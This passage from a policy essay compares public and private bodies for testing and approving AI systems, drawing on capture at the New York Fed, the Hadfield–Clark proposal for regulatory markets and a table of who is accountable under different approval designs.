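Public bodies can also use classified information. A private tester may not know which details about nuclear weapons a model must never reveal, and a government can't safely tell every tester. This is a strong argument for government testing when the danger is misuse. It is weaker for decisions about oversight, because the evidence on whether a coding agent can work alone is mostly in the company's own logs.

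A government examiner can work without a fee from the company it examines, but it may still have a conflict of interest. The British technology department and the US Commerce Department house the institutes that test AI products, and both departments also promote their countries' AI industries.

Private bodies can pay staff more than government institutes can. US civil-service salaries generally stop just below $200,000, while METR has advertised up to $503,000. Private bodies can also change a test within days, whereas the FRONTIER Act would give officials 180 days to write the first rules for IVOs. If many private firms entered the market, they could assess far more systems at once than a single agency.

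Private firms are also more distant from politics, and the recent history of CAISI and the PCAOB strengthens this argument for using them. A new administration can't dismiss METR's chief executive, but it could revoke a private firm's licence, so a private approving authority would be independent of politics only if the licensing agency was too. The FRONTIER Act does little to ensure the agency's independence, because the Commerce Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary who grants the licences.

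### Capture at the New York Fed

Anthropic has cited bank supervision as a model for embedded evaluators. Examiners from the Federal Reserve work inside the largest US banks and have a legal right to see their records. These examiners should have resisted capture by the banks if legal powers and public salaries were enough to prevent it.

In 2009, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to find out why its supervisors had missed the dangers that led to the financial crisis. Beim interviewed staff and found that many deferred to the banks and were afraid to contradict their own superiors. Some believed they needed good relations with a bank to get information that the law already entitled them to. One told him that regulatory capture had set in within their first three weeks on the job.

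Carmen Segarra joined the New York Fed in 2011 to examine Goldman Sachs, and lost her job after seven months. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, which ProPublica and *This American Life* reported on in 2014. In one deal, Goldman had agreed to hold shares for the Spanish bank Santander, which made Santander look better capitalised. A senior Fed official privately called it "legal but shady". The terms appeared to require the Fed's consent, but the examiners raised this only gently when they met Goldman. Afterwards, one of them worried about discouraging Goldman from disclosing such deals in future. The Hugging Face investigators, who had no legal right to be there, had a similar worry about OpenAI.

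Segarra also said her superiors had pressed her to soften her finding that Goldman lacked a proper policy on conflicts of interest. The New York Fed denied wrongdoing and said it had dismissed her for poor performance. Courts rejected her lawsuit on legal grounds without deciding whether her account was true. Her recordings cover one team at one bank, and Beim's interviews came just after a crisis, when staff had reason to be critical. Banks in the New York Fed's district also elect six of its nine directors, which makes it different from an ordinary public agency.

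*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) compares federal and state supervisors in the US, who take turns examining many of the same banks under the same rules. The schedule is fixed, so banks can't choose the more lenient supervisor. Federal supervisors lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often as state supervisors did. The study linked state leniency partly to concern for the local economy and weaker resources, and found little support for the idea that examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs at banks. A national AI agency could be lenient out of a similar concern for the economy if its government saw a developer as a national champion.

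Public examiners can be captured, though nothing here shows that private ones would have done better. The New York Fed's experience suggests separating the examiners who work inside a company from the officials who make decisions about it. The Federal Reserve later moved much of the authority over the largest banks from New York to a committee led from Washington. For AI, evaluators embedded at a developer could collect the evidence and state their conclusions, and officials who had never worked there could decide whether to approve the developer's request.

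### Regulatory markets

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark propose a larger role for private firms. The government would set targets, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license private regulators to meet them. Every AI company would have to buy the services of one of these regulators and follow its rules. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would revoke the licence of any that missed its target.

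Judging private regulators by how many serious failures they allow could work well where such failures are frequent enough to count. Suppose the target is one serious failure a year for every 1,000 agents, and a private regulator oversees 20,000 agents. The government should expect 20 failures a year. If a careless regulator allows 40, the government will probably notice within a year.

Because catastrophes are rare, a careless regulator could look as good as a careful one for years, as careless rating agencies could before a slump. If the target were at most a 1% chance of catastrophe a year, a regulator that allowed twice that risk would still have an 82% chance of getting through a decade without one. Meanwhile, it could offer clients looser rules and lower prices, and attract business as lenient testing stations did in New York.

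Hadfield and Clark recognise that companies might capture their private regulators, and rely on the government to supervise those regulators. For rare disasters, the government would need to judge a regulator's methods as well as its results, which requires much of the expertise that the market was supposed to supply. The government could still save work by testing whether each regulator finds deliberately planted flaws, and leaving the regulator to examine individual companies.

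### Who answers for a wrong approval

Most realistic proposals combine public and private bodies. They differ in who makes the final decision and who is accountable if it is wrong.

| Design | Example | Who decides | Who answers for a wrong decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government tests, developer decides | AISI and CAISI | The developer | The developer |
| Private parties test, government decides | US approval of new drugs | The agency | The agency, mostly politically; testers if they falsified results |
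| Government licenses private approvers | Notified bodies in the EU | The private approver | The approver, through its licence and sometimes in court |
| Private firm assesses, government can intervene | The FRONTIER Act | The developer, unless the Secretary issues an order | The developer; the IVO through its licence; the Secretary politically |

The second design makes responsibility clearest. If an official had to sign before a developer could remove human approvals from its internal agents, nobody could claim that the decision belonged to someone else. But victims rarely win damages from a government for a poor regulatory judgement, though they have a better chance if officials broke a specific rule. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court allowed a lawsuit over a polio vaccine to proceed because officials had allegedly licensed it without receiving the required test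 data. A law on AI approvals could create similar duties, for example by forbidding officials to approve a system before they have received the evaluators' full report and the results for the final version. The requirement for final-version results would have covered GPT-5.5's safeguards.

Licensing private firms to approve AI systems divides the work, but it also divides the blame when an approval proves wrong. In the PIP case, the certifier could blame the manufacturer's fraud, and the authority that had designated the certifier had not approved the implants itself. An AI approver with the FRONTIER Act's immunity would be even less exposed to claims from victims.

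A law could require both a private approver and a public official to consent. If each alone would miss 20% of unsafe applications, and their mistakes were independent, together they would miss only 4%. But each might check less carefully because the other was checking too. If both came to miss 50%, they would approve 25% of unsafe applications, more than the 20% a single careful examiner would approve. Each would find it harder to rely on the other if they examined different things, such as the agent's behaviour and the company's ability to stop it.

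The choice between public and private approvers may depend largely on the number of requests. If 1,000 businesses each asked twice a year to reduce oversight of their AI agents, and each request took one examiner two weeks, the work would occupy about 90 people full time, nearly as many as AISI's technical staff in 2025. Licensed private approvers would be more practical for these requests, particularly if the businesses could reverse the agents' actions. The few companies that build frontier models would make far fewer requests, with much more at stake, so a public agency could reasonably decide those itself. It would still need private evaluators to gather much of the evidence, and a budget several times CAISI's.
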